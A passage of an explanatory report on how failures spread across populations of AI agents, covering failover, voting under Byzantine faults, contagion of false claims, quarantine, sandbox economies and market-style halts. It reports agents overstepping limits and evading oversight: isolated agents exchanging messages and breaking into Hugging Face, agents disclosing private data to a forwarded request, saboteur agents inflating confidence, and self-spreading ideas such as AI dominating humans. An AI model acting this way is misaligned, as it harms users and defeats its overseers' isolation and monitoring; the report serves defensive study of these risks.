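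The proposed explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles what it would have written anyway, while the same text may be new to a model with a different background. Smaller portions also limit how much bad text each model takes in once quality has started to fall.

The models had between 124 million and 355 million parameters, while Hodel and West estimate that today's leading models have trillions. Real developers also filter their data and keep collecting human writing. For both reasons, the numbers four and 16 don't show how many companies should train models. The score is also an average over all the models in a group, whereas a user can choose the best one. The experiment did not test whether the models made the same mistakes at the same time. It supports the narrower point that the right amount of diversity depends on the time horizon, and that a test of this year's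 models would favour concentration even where several models do better in the long run.

Hodel and West suggest that policy start with more openness about how companies train their models, then move to monitoring how similar the models are. Governments would only then subsidise models built on less common data, or limit any one model's dominance.

### Weaker models and the cost of being different

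Some researchers doubt that monoculture is as harmful as is often claimed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick comparison with crop disease is not a convincing case against it. They doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that every employer rejects the same person, and think that some considerations favour a single algorithm over many. Raghavan is familiar with the risks, having co-written the 2021 proof that a better shared algorithm can leave two employers worse off.

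The most obvious drawback of mixing models is that some will be worse than the best. Suppose the best model misreads 1 per cent of port notices and the runner-up misreads 3 per cent. If every importer uses the best model, they all fail together on one notice in 100. If half of them switch to the runner-up, the average failure rate doubles to 2 per cent. But they all fail together on only about one notice in 3,300 if the two models' errors are unrelated, or about one in 330 if the errors coincide ten times as often. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for a city to lose all its food deliveries than to lose half of them.

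A less safe model is harder to justify than a less accurate one. A car that is more likely to hit pedestrians endangers them every day, while it might block the road to a fire only once. A diversity requirement could apply only to models that meet a minimum safety standard, but this would leave fewer models to choose from, and they may resemble one another. A rule about thresholds or timing avoids the problem because every firm can keep the best model.

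How much coordination suffers also depends on what is varied. A rule requiring varied instructions could leave agents with clashing conventions, as in the ambulance experiment, unless it exempts shared formats and right-of-way rules. Varying training data might cause the same clash by accident, and nobody would know until the agents interacted. Staggering bookings is much less risky, unless the job requires all the agents to act at once.

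Diversity rules can also make firms more alike by narrowing the range of permitted algorithms. According to Meng and Chen, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has cautioned that overly prescriptive rules could have this effect. If a regulator approves three risk formulas, for example, most firms may adopt the cheapest. The danger is greatest when a rule lists acceptable models or methods. A rule that instead limits how closely firms' actions coincide lets each firm choose its own methods.

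The hardest objection to answer is that a firm that moves to a less popular model pays for the switch and may get a worse product, while most of the benefit goes to others. Meng and Chen give further reasons why competition will not produce diversity by itself. Firms draw on the same good sources of data. An employee whose choice of model fails is in less trouble if it was the standard one. AI also helps competitors copy a better method within days. Firms are therefore unlikely to diversify enough voluntarily.

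Making diversity compulsory solves that problem, but the burden depends on what has to differ. Moving customers between providers means new contracts, new tests and sometimes a weaker model. In Kohli's market, dispersed risk settings had no measurable cost for clients on average, but an individual client could still do badly if their agent happened to sell last in a crash. That client might reasonably ask why they were given the late threshold. Assigning thresholds by lot, within limits that suit each client, would at least make the choice fair.

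## What takes over when an agent or its model fails?

Making agents differ can limit how many of them fail at once, but those that do fail leave work unfinished. Suppose an importer's agent is booking 40 containers when its provider's service goes down. It has booked 23 and requested a 24th but received no reply, so that container may or may not have a place on a ship. Switching to a fallback, called failover, takes five steps. The firm has to detect the failure, withdraw the failed agent's authority, pass on the state of the task, start the fallback, and later return the work and reconcile the records.

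### Noticing the failure and stopping the agent

An outage is easy to detect because the agent stops replying. Ordinary software can also catch a reply in the wrong format. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI agents in which a fallback layer handled 414 failures of the scoring process. Providers' content rules had blocked the request in 53 per cent of these cases, the software could not parse the reply in about 45 per cent, and only six cases were login failures. A monitor that checked only for outages would have missed nearly all of them.

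A wrong answer is much harder to catch than a late or malformed one. An agent that reads 03-07-2026 as 7 March instead of 3 July still replies promptly and in the right format, so the firm needs an independent check, such as comparing each booking with the port's own list of open terminals.

Such checks also raise false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 bookings are wrong, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It will flag nine wrong bookings and about 50 correct ones, so about 85 per cent of the handovers it triggers will be unnecessary. If handovers are risky, a more sensitive detector can do more harm than good.

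After detecting a failure, the firm must make sure the old agent can no longer act. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model surrounded by a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. Shutting off the model does not cancel orders the harness has already sent. The agent may also just be slow, in which case it can resume after its replacement has started, and both may book the same containers.

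A common solution is to number each handover. If the old agent holds number 7 and its replacement holds number 8, the booking system refuses any order marked 7 once it has received one marked 8. This works even if the old agent is never notified that it has been replaced. But the booking system has to enforce the rule, and an importer usually cannot change a shipping line's software. The importer may have to cancel the old agent's password instead, which works only if the two agents have separate passwords.

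### Passing on an unfinished task

The replacement needs information about what its predecessor was asked to do, had done and was waiting for. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested what happens when software that routes requests between providers does not pass on this information. Both work for Metriqual, which develops such software. They wrote 150 conversations that each began with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, and ended with a question about it. Just as the question arrived, they simulated a failure of the first model, GPT-4o-mini, and sent the conversation to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

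Over five runs, the second model recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation and in none when it received only the last message. The second result was certain in advance because the last message didn't contain the answer. But every request still got a reply when the model received only the last message, so a monitor that measured only availability would have recorded a perfect failover.

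Passing on the history also went wrong in an early version. With five conversations running at once, nearly all the facts survived, but with 100, only about 28 per cent did, because the test software mixed up histories from different conversations. A firm that made the same mistake could send one customer's details to another.

The replacement cannot tell from the conversation history whether the 24th container is booked. It should ask the shipping line, or repeat the request with the same reference number if the line's system recognises duplicates. If it can do neither, it has to risk booking the container twice or not at all.

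### Inheriting a mistake

A complete history also includes the old agent's errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well models deal with such errors, using 129 that agents had made in simulated tasks such as telephone support, banking and managing personal apps. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue, mostly with another model's history. A fallback agent that takes over after an undetected mistake is in much the same position.

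The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16 per cent of its runs without help and 27 per cent with a repair plan. Full recovery meant correcting the error, completing the task and, where there was a user, telling them about the error. Across all the models, about 2 per cent of runs corrected the error without help. The share was no higher when the model was told where the error was, but it was 11 per cent with a plan. Telling the fallback that "step 12 was wrong" may therefore achieve little unless the message also explains how to fix the error.

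Dokme and colleagues confirmed a working repair for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 were repairable. On the repairable errors it faced, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered in 54 per cent of runs with a plan. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and several were small. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the best agents would perform, but GPT-6.1-sol was still far from reliable.

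In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test still left the original errors in place, including some duplicate payments. A firm that judged its fallback by completed tasks would have counted all 40 as successes.

The researchers followed 30 errors step by step. Fourteen were still repairable when the task ended. For nine others, the researchers could identify when the error became irreparable, and in every case it was at the mistaken action itself. No fallback can repair such errors, however quickly it starts, so an agent needs a check before it takes an irreversible step.

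### Returning the work

Switching back as soon as the original service recovers can cause a second failure. During a Claude outage on 2 March 2026, Anthropic announced a fix at 15:25 UTC, but at 16:50 it was investigating new errors on its Opus 4.6 model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). Early the next morning, errors again spread across several of its services. An importer that returned its work at the first announcement might have had to move it again within an hour and a half. Waiting for several hours of normal service and returning a few tasks at a time reduces this risk.

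The firm then has to reconcile what the two agents did. It should compare both agents' records with the shipping line's, cancel duplicates and give the original agent the corrected list. It should check the records again after the original agent has resumed, because the agent may undo the corrections. In 20 of 180 runs where Dokme and colleagues' software had corrected the error before the model continued, the model undid the correction at least once.

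### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is useful only if it survives whatever stopped the original agent.

| Fallback | Failures it covers | Failures it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the agent | A crash, a broken connection or one faulty machine | Provider outages, withdrawal of the model, misreadings and false data |
| An agent on a different provider's model | One provider's outage, withdrawal of one model and some of its errors | Errors common to many models, false data, and any cloud or login service that both use |
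| A simple verified program | Outages of every model and mistakes in their reasoning | False data, faulty sensors and failure of the firm's own computers |
| A person | Model outages and situations that nobody programmed for | Misleading documents and broken booking systems |
| A safe stop | Any failure after which doing nothing is acceptable | Harm already done, and faults that block the stop command |

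A copy is the cheapest fallback and does the whole job, but it covers the fewest kinds of failure. A person covers many more, but only for a few agents at a time. If 200 agents fail together and each leaves one unfinished task that takes 15 minutes to sort out, the work takes 50 person-hours, or ten hours for a staff of five. Staff who have not booked a container themselves for a year will take longer.

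Stopping an agent requires no skill or extra capacity, but it is not always safe. An agent that stops before making a payment usually does little harm, but if it stops after buying fresh fish and before arranging refrigerated transport, the fish spoils. Developers therefore have to define a safe stopping point for each stage of a task, and may need to let the agent finish a stage before it stops.

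### A simple program standing guard

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A monitor lets the capable controller run until the system nears a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover it. The monitor then switches control to the simple controller.

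Suppose an agent runs the refrigeration in an importer's cold store and tries to use electricity when it is cheap. The food must stay below 5 °C. The fallback is a thermostat that turns the cooling on full. In the worst case, the store warms by 0.1 °C a minute, the monitor reads the temperature once a minute, and the cooling takes ten minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must switch when:

temperature + warming rate × (time between readings + time for the cooling to work) ≥ limit

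The store could warm by 0.1 × 11, or 1.1 °C, before the cooling takes effect, so the monitor has to switch before the store gets warmer than 3.9 °C. Even with a perfect thermostat, switching at 5 °C would be too late.

In this design, the monitor has to check only whether the thermostat can still keep the food cold. This avoids the hardest part of detection, which is working out whether the agent has made a mistake, misread an electricity price or come under an attacker's control. The firm can also replace the agent with a newer one without proving the thermostat safe again.

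But the guarantee holds only if the thermometer works and the assumed warming rate is the worst case. It is also hard to extend to tasks with no measurable safe limit. A program can block a booking at a terminal on the port's closed list or spending above a fixed sum, but no short program can check whether a contract is fair. In such tasks, a Simplex design can prevent certain disasters, but it doesn't show that the agent did the job well.

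### Voting instead of switching

Voting can hide a failure without first identifying which agent failed. The number of voters needed depends on how they might fail.

If failed agents simply stop, a group needs 2f + 1 members to tolerate f failures. To tolerate one failure, it needs three agents, so that the two that remain are still a majority. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member's record prevents the group from approving two conflicting decisions, provided working agents follow the rules, remember their votes and eventually receive one another's messages.

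Computer scientists call a failure Byzantine if the failed member may do anything, including telling different members different things. In a group of N, up to f members might never reply, so the others can wait for only N − f votes. Two sets of N − f votes have at least N − 2f members in common. Up to f of these may be dishonest, so at least one honest member is certain to be in both sets only if:

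N − 2f > f, or N ≥ 3f + 1

A group therefore needs four agents and three matching votes to tolerate one such member, and seven agents and five matching votes to tolerate two. The guarantee assumes that messages eventually arrive, no agent can forge another's vote, no more than f agents misbehave, and the rest check each proposal correctly.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the smaller number for language models by treating their wrong answers as crashes. This is doubtful, because a mistaken agent casts a wrong vote, while a crashed agent casts none. In a group of three, two correct agents can still outvote a mistaken one if a trusted program collects each vote directly. But neither formula helps if more than f agents are wrong.

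### Voters with the same flaw

If four agents run on a model that misreads the port's date, all four can follow the voting rules and still approve the wrong booking. Voting tolerates f faulty agents only if the total number of agents, N, is at least 3f + 1. Here every agent is faulty, so f equals N and the condition cannot be met. Adding more copies does not help because each one raises both N and f by one.

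He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the theory to cover agents that follow the voting rules but judge wrongly. Let e be the largest number of rule-following agents likely to approve the same wrong action, and u the largest number likely to withhold support from a right one. Let q be the number of votes needed to act. It follows that q must meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a wrong action cannot get enough votes
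- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a right action still can
- 2q − N > f, so that the group cannot approve two conflicting actions

With ten agents, of which one may be dishonest, three may share a mistake and two may fail to support a correct action, a rule requiring either six or seven votes will work. If six may share a mistake, a safe rule must require at least eight votes but a usable one can require at most seven, so no voting rule is both safe and usable. The theory shows what a firm needs to measure, but e, the number of agents that may share a mistake, is as hard to estimate as any other rare joint failure.

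Agents running on different models can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the smallest number of faulty sources that could mislead enough voters to approve an action. Suppose five agents vote on whether a terminal is open, three votes decide, and three of the agents read the same port feed. If that one feed is stale, it can mislead all three and decide the result, even if all five agents run on different models.

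Adding two more agents while still requiring three votes changes nothing, because the same three can still decide. Requiring four votes means at least one other source must also fail. Giving each of the original five agents its own source means three sources must fail. The sources must be independent, so two websites that copy the port's feed count as one.

He and Yu's analysis is theory supported by simulations, so it does not show how often real agents are misled in this way. They also count any agent that reads a bad source as possibly misled, although a good agent might notice that the feed is stale. But a firm can list its agents' sources without waiting for an estimate of how often the agents' errors coincide.

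### Can language models run the vote?

Classical protocols assume that each member runs a fixed program. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by exchanging messages instead of following one. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and they all had to agree on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

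With no saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. Mentioning in the prompt that saboteurs might exist cut the larger model's success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Most failures were stalemates rather than agreements on a wrong number, and adding real saboteurs mainly caused more stalemates.

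Both models are small, so stronger ones may do much better. But if every agent is honest and sees every starting number, a few lines of code can solve the problem by choosing the lowest one. Firms can have language models supply the answers and a conventional program count the votes, so they have little reason to let the models negotiate the voting procedure.

Other experiments give more weight to some agents' answers. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weighted answers by confidence and reported success with six of seven agents faulty, far beyond the classical limit. When they estimated confidence from the models' internal activity and every agent could communicate with every other, all seven agents reached the right answer on both mathematics and safety questions. When the agents stated their own confidence, final accuracy was 90 per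 cent on the mathematics questions but only 30 per cent on the safety questions.

These results don't overturn the 3f + 1 rule, which has to hold whatever the faulty members do. Most of the faulty agents in Zheng and colleagues' tests were weaker models, and each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. In that setting, confidence can be a good guide to who is right.

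An agent's stated confidence stops being a good guide when the agent lies about it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested reliance on stated confidence in groups of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one saboteur that always claimed complete confidence. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0 per cent before the agents exchanged answers to 14.3 per cent afterwards, because the saboteur persuaded agents that had started with the right answer.

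In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards a limited number of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Average accuracy in the same test stayed at 69.5 per cent, so the method prevented the saboteur from doing damage but did not raise the average. However, the test had only 30 questions, and an agent cannot filter out a mistake it would have made itself.

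The method also needs many calls, one per agent to start and two per agent in each round. Seven agents taking three rounds would make 49 calls instead of seven. That may be acceptable for an occasional large payment but not for every container booking, especially during an outage, when capacity is short.

### When everyone switches at once

A fallback that works for one firm may fail when thousands of firms use it together. Suppose three providers serve 40, 35 and 25 per cent of agents. If the largest fails, the other two must do all the work with services that previously handled 60 per cent of it. Their load rises by 40/60, or about 67 per cent. For a failed provider with a share s of the market, the average increase for the survivors is:

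extra load = s / (1 − s)

After such an increase, a provider that normally uses 60 per cent of its capacity would be full, and one that normally uses 80 per cent would have a third more work than it could handle. If the second-largest provider then failed, the last would face four times its usual load. The second failure would be a cascade, even though neither provider's models had made a mistake.

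The average also assumes that displaced customers move to the remaining providers in proportion to those providers' sizes. If all of them had chosen the second-largest provider as their backup, its load would rise from 35 to 75, an increase of 114 per cent, while the smallest provider's load would not change. Each customer could still have tested that backup successfully on an ordinary day, when the others were not switching to it.

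Retries make the overload worse. In Pandey and Singh's tests, 100 conversations switched at once to a free Google service that accepted 15 requests a minute. The software retried every two seconds for each conversation, or 3,000 times a minute in total. These retries locked it out of the fallback service and eventually crashed it.

The remedy was to make each conversation wait longer after each refusal, with a random addition so that they did not all return together:

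wait in seconds = the smaller of 30 and (2^a + a random number between 0 and 1)

Here a is the number of earlier retries. The first wait is between one and two seconds, the second between two and three, and the third between four and five. Spacing retries this way prevents a retry storm but does not add capacity. Even with perfect spacing, a service that accepts 15 requests a minute needs nearly seven minutes to handle 100.

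Firms can reduce the load by deciding in advance which work can wait. If half of the failed provider's work is not urgent, the surviving providers' load rises by 33 per cent instead of 67. Simple programs and safe stops also take work away from the surviving models. A firm can also pay a provider to reserve capacity, but the reservation is worthless if the provider has sold the same spare machines to several customers who all need them on the same day. Power grids handle this problem with rules on reserves.

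### Outages and withdrawals in 2026

Recent incidents show that some obvious fallbacks can fail along with the original model. On 24 August 2026, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 at the same time. An agent set to switch from one of them to another could have met the same errors. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* reported that developers' requests had failed, and that 41 per cent of complaints on the tracking site Downdetector concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One user predicted that people running agents overnight would find their work undone in the morning, but this prediction does not show how many did.

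A fallback from another company may also depend on a service that the main agent uses, without the customer knowing. *Küresel çapta kesinti*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, linked a Claude outage to failures in Microsoft's systems that had begun the previous evening. The link is uncertain. outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026) records an incident on 13 November that affected the same services, and relays Anthropic's notice of a login problem without mentioning Microsoft. If the link was real, a firm whose backup agent ran on Microsoft's systems could have lost both Claude and its backup.

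Withdrawals can last much longer than outages. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days after the export-control directive that Lagarde described. Many tasks that a firm can put off for an afternoon can't wait that long, and few firms could have staff do all their agents' work in the meantime. A wider directive could also have cut off access to a backup model from another American company. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines would be harder to withdraw, though it might be less capable.

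A provider can also restrict what a model does without taking it offline. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could cover working agents, but press reports described a pause in training. It is unclear whether any customer's agent stopped. If a provider disabled tools for customers, a model might still answer questions but be unable to book anything, and a monitor that checked only for replies would report it as healthy.

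### Recovering a whole institution

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of stronger fallbacks for banks. Her immediate concern was that AI would help attackers find weaknesses in software, and that rushed repairs could themselves cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. She urged authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely. She asked, without proposing rules, whether important firms should have completely separate failover systems, be able to rebuild core systems from "bare metal", or be able to take over one another's basic functions.

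A completely separate system offers the fastest recovery because it is already running when the main one fails. A bank that relies on agents would need a separate model, cloud company, login service and data sources for it. The two systems still need the same account records, and a link that copies every change within seconds will also copy false entries. Keeping older copies limits the damage, but the bank then has to reconstruct the transactions made since the last clean copy.

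Rebuilding from bare metal means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything from trusted copies. This removes tampering that a switch to a running backup might leave in place, but it takes longer. A bank could restore an agent's instructions, tools and records this way, but not a commercial model that exists only on the provider's machines.

Having one bank run another's basic functions protects customers even when their own bank cannot recover quickly. Breeden's example was Ukraine's Power Banking programme, launched in 2022, in which banks formed a shared network of branches equipped to stay open during blackouts. Limiting the help to basic functions also eases the capacity problem, since a bank may be able to let a competitor's customers withdraw cash but not to process their mortgages.

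Such an arrangement needs agreed data formats, permission to see customers' balances and a way to settle debts between the banks afterwards. The rescuing bank must also keep working through the original failure, so two banks whose payment agents depend on the same provider could not rescue each other from its outage, even if each bank's backup plan looked sound on its own.

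## Can trouble be kept from spreading, or the whole population be halted?

A fallback replaces an agent that has failed, but by then other agents may have acted on what it wrote. An agent reads text from many sources, including messages from other agents, shared files and its own notes from earlier tasks. It can base its next piece of work on a false statement in any of them, and other agents then read that work. If an importer's agent wrongly writes "terminal open" in a shared planning file, a haulier's agent may assign drivers, and a warehouse's agent may book staff to unload the trucks.

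Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process by following one false claim through a team of agents. Let b be the chance that an agent that reads the claim in one colleague's work relies on it in the next round. If m colleagues rely on it:

chance of adopting the claim = 1 − (1 − b)^m

In teams where all the agents could message one another, the best estimate of b was 0.37. At that value, one colleague would persuade an agent 37 per cent of the time, and three would do so 75 per cent of the time, even if all three had copied the claim from the same file.

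Agents can also drop a claim, with a chance of d per round. If each agent reads k others, a claim that only a few agents hold will spread when:

b × k > d

Xie and colleagues estimated d at 0.025 or less in all four team layouts they fitted, so agents hardly ever abandoned the claim once they had relied on it. With b at 0.37, each agent would have to read fewer than 0.07 others on average for the claim to die out. Cutting connections can slow a claim or keep it from part of a population, but it will not disappear among connected agents like these unless correction improves. The model resembles those for infectious diseases, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) also uses epidemiology to relate the spread of failures to the pattern of connections.

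To measure the spread, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the six popular software frameworks they used for building teams of agents, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. This probably overstates the danger from everyday mistakes, because developers train models to trust their standing instructions. In most tests, a bare false claim in an ordinary message affected the final result less than 12 per cent of the time, though claims presented with false authority usually got through.

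### Who talks to whom

The layout of a team affects how much damage one bad agent can do. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three layouts, using two existing systems for each. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents exchange work as equals. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent receives answers from several others. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

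Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 23.7 per cent in linear ones. They attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller loss to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can notice when one is wrong, whereas an agent in a line sees only one. Performance also fell more for code (22.6 per cent), where one bad line can break a program, than for translation (4.7 per cent).

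However, the faulty agent was never the one at the top. Xie and colleagues tested both positions in two frameworks with a central agent. When the error started with a worker, 9.7 per cent of agents took it up in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. When it started with the central agent, every agent took it up in both frameworks. A hierarchy therefore protects a team from a bad worker but makes it depend on the central agent. An importer with such a team should check the central agent's work most carefully.

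Huang and colleagues tested only two systems per layout, using models that are now old, so their percentages are a rough guide. Their ranking of the layouts is more credible because it was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

Trouble also spreads less when agents can't all message each other directly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents holding them to pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had altered instructions that promoted such an idea. The idea often spread when that agent could message all the others, but much less when it could message only one, which then had to pass the idea on to the rest. However, the researchers had developed these ideas through repeated selection in teams where all the agents could message each other. When they selected for survival over longer routes in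 a second experiment, some ideas lasted through ten handovers from one agent to the next.

Agents in the second experiment lost their conversation history after every meeting and kept only their files. The ideas survived because agents had written them into those files, so restarting an agent will not remove the ideas if the agent keeps the same files. Many ideas also changed as they passed between agents but still spread just as well, and a filter that searched for the original wording would miss the later versions.

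### Would a mixed population slow the spread?

Models differ greatly in how readily they adopt harmful ideas. In the teams of coding agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, the idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes two of the three resistant models, so independent replication would be valuable.

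Suppose that each affected agent meets k others before somebody deals with it, and passes the idea on in a fraction p of those meetings. If a fraction v of the population runs on models that resist the idea, the number of affected agents grows only when:

k × p × (1 − v) > 1

If each affected agent had ten meetings and a 40 per cent chance of passing the idea on at each one, it would affect four others in a population with no resistance. Resistant models would have to make up at least three-quarters of the population to stop the growth. If the chance were 20 per cent, half would be enough. These figures assume that agents meet at random. A few resistant agents could have the same effect if all messages between two groups had to pass through them.

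The benefit here comes from resistance, not from variety. A population running only the most resistant model would do better than a mixed one until someone found an idea that got past that model. Every agent would then be exposed.

*Contagion Networks* (2026), which measures how strongly agents that evaluate work shift one another's preferences, reports a result that counts against mixing models. Among three agents on one model, the influence was between 0.14 and 0.30. An earlier study had put the influence of GPT-4o on DeepSeek at 0.85 to 1.3, which *Contagion Networks* describes as three to five times stronger. This compares one pair of models in one study with one model in another, so differences in method could explain the gap. The layout made a clearer difference, as shifts in preference faded when the three agents worked in a chain and grew when all three were connected to one another.

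The largest live test also leaves open whether using different models limits the spread. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, post on forums, send messages and trade. The testers sent one agent a message that asked for private data and told it to forward the request. All six agents in the test group received the request and disclosed data. The agents ran on several versions of GPT, but there was no single-model group for comparison, and models from one provider may share weaknesses.

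Microsoft reports elsewhere that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to such manipulation in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the network. Because the models differed, the comparison does not show whether the network itself made agents more vulnerable. These experiments also cannot settle whether mixing slows the spread, because none of them introduced the same fault into mixed and uniform populations with the same connections.

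### Limits, checks and quarantine

The message in Microsoft's test went round the group for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached a limit on how many actions they could take. The platform also made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, but a limit on one channel does little if agents can use another, and this message travelled directly from agent to agent.

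Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times agents can forward a message. If every agent forwards it to three others, a limit of three steps confines it to 39 other agents (3 + 9 + 27). A fourth step would add 81. The platform's software has to keep the count, because agents may reword what they pass on. In another of Microsoft's tests, an agent rewrote a stranger's request as its own friendly questionnaire, and nothing in the new text showed that the request came from the stranger.

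Quarantine means cutting a suspect agent off from others while someone investigates. It has to cover shared files and tools as well as messages, or the fault can still spread through them. It also requires records of which agents exchanged what, since agents the suspect has already reached may need quarantine too.

Screening messages can keep the connections between agents open. Xie and colleagues built software that breaks each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it. Depending on the setting, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or looks for evidence on some or all of them. The screening kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. But a language model does part of the checking, and it may miss the same errors as the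 agents.

Xie and colleagues also found that an error affected one round of work when it was corrected at the second step, compared with 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at the sixth. Delay therefore creates more work to redo, but this result does not show that agents become harder to persuade, because the measure includes errors made before the correction and so tends to rise with any delay.

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but it might not help against an ordinary mistake, such as a misread date, because the mistake does not look like an attempt to recruit anyone.

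The connections that let trouble spread between agents can also spread warnings. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy, and others later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Cutting every connection would also have kept the manifesto from reaching them.

### Sandbox economies

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for much stricter separation. It argues that AI able to do everything people routinely do may first appear as a network of specialised agents that hire one another, before any single agent can do all of it. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the network can do. The paper proposes that the agents trade inside a "sandbox", a controlled environment separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. A closed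 sandbox would have no links to the outside, while a partly open one would have a few defined and monitored channels.

| What crosses a boundary | How the sandbox controls it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data coming in | Approved gateways replace direct access to the web | Whoever approves the gateways |
| Payments, program actions and messages going out | The sandbox holds them until someone has checked them | A person |
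| Requests between groups of agents inside | They pass through a slow, monitored gateway | The market's operator, through preset rules |
| New agents | Each needs a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner | Whoever runs the register |

The internal boundaries are meant to stop agents from combining abilities too easily. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to sensitive data.

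Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "leakage problem". Agents are useful because they affect the real world, but any channel that lets them do this could also let trouble out. The importers' agents could rehearse in a closed sandbox, but they could not book a container from inside it. A closed sandbox therefore suits testing, while working agents need a partly open one.

Human checks would also require many people. If agents attempted 10,000 outside actions a day and each check took two minutes, checking them all would take about 42 people working full-time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the checkers. Breeden considers human oversight of every action unrealistic. Checking only large or irreversible actions would take fewer people but could miss a cascade of small ones.

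The proposal is a design for future networks and includes no experiment showing that the boundaries would hold. It would also give whoever controls the gateways considerable power, including the power to shut out competitors.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during the July incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Operators should therefore test isolation by trying to pass messages between agents that should be isolated.

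### What stock-market halts can teach

If separation fails, an operator can still halt the agents, as stock exchanges have long halted trading. In the United States, share trading stops across the market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent stops trading until the next day. The pauses give traders time to check the news and potential buyers time to come forward.

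A visible threshold can also speed up the selling it is supposed to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs to sell soon. Waiting until the afternoon would gain 1 per cent if the market stayed open but lose 4 per cent if a halt trapped the investor overnight. It pays to sell at once if:

chance of a halt × 4 > (1 − chance of a halt) × 1

That is true whenever the chance exceeds 20 per cent. Each sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt and gives other investors a reason to sell.

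China's experience fits this account. On 4 January 2016, the country introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. Prices crossed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, each time falling from the first to the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

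Investors also had other reasons to sell, including worries about China's economy and currency, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the breaker. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which probably made matters worse, since any investor who stayed after the first pause risked being locked in almost at once. The American thresholds are further apart, and in March 2020 prices there reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days but never the 13 per cent one.

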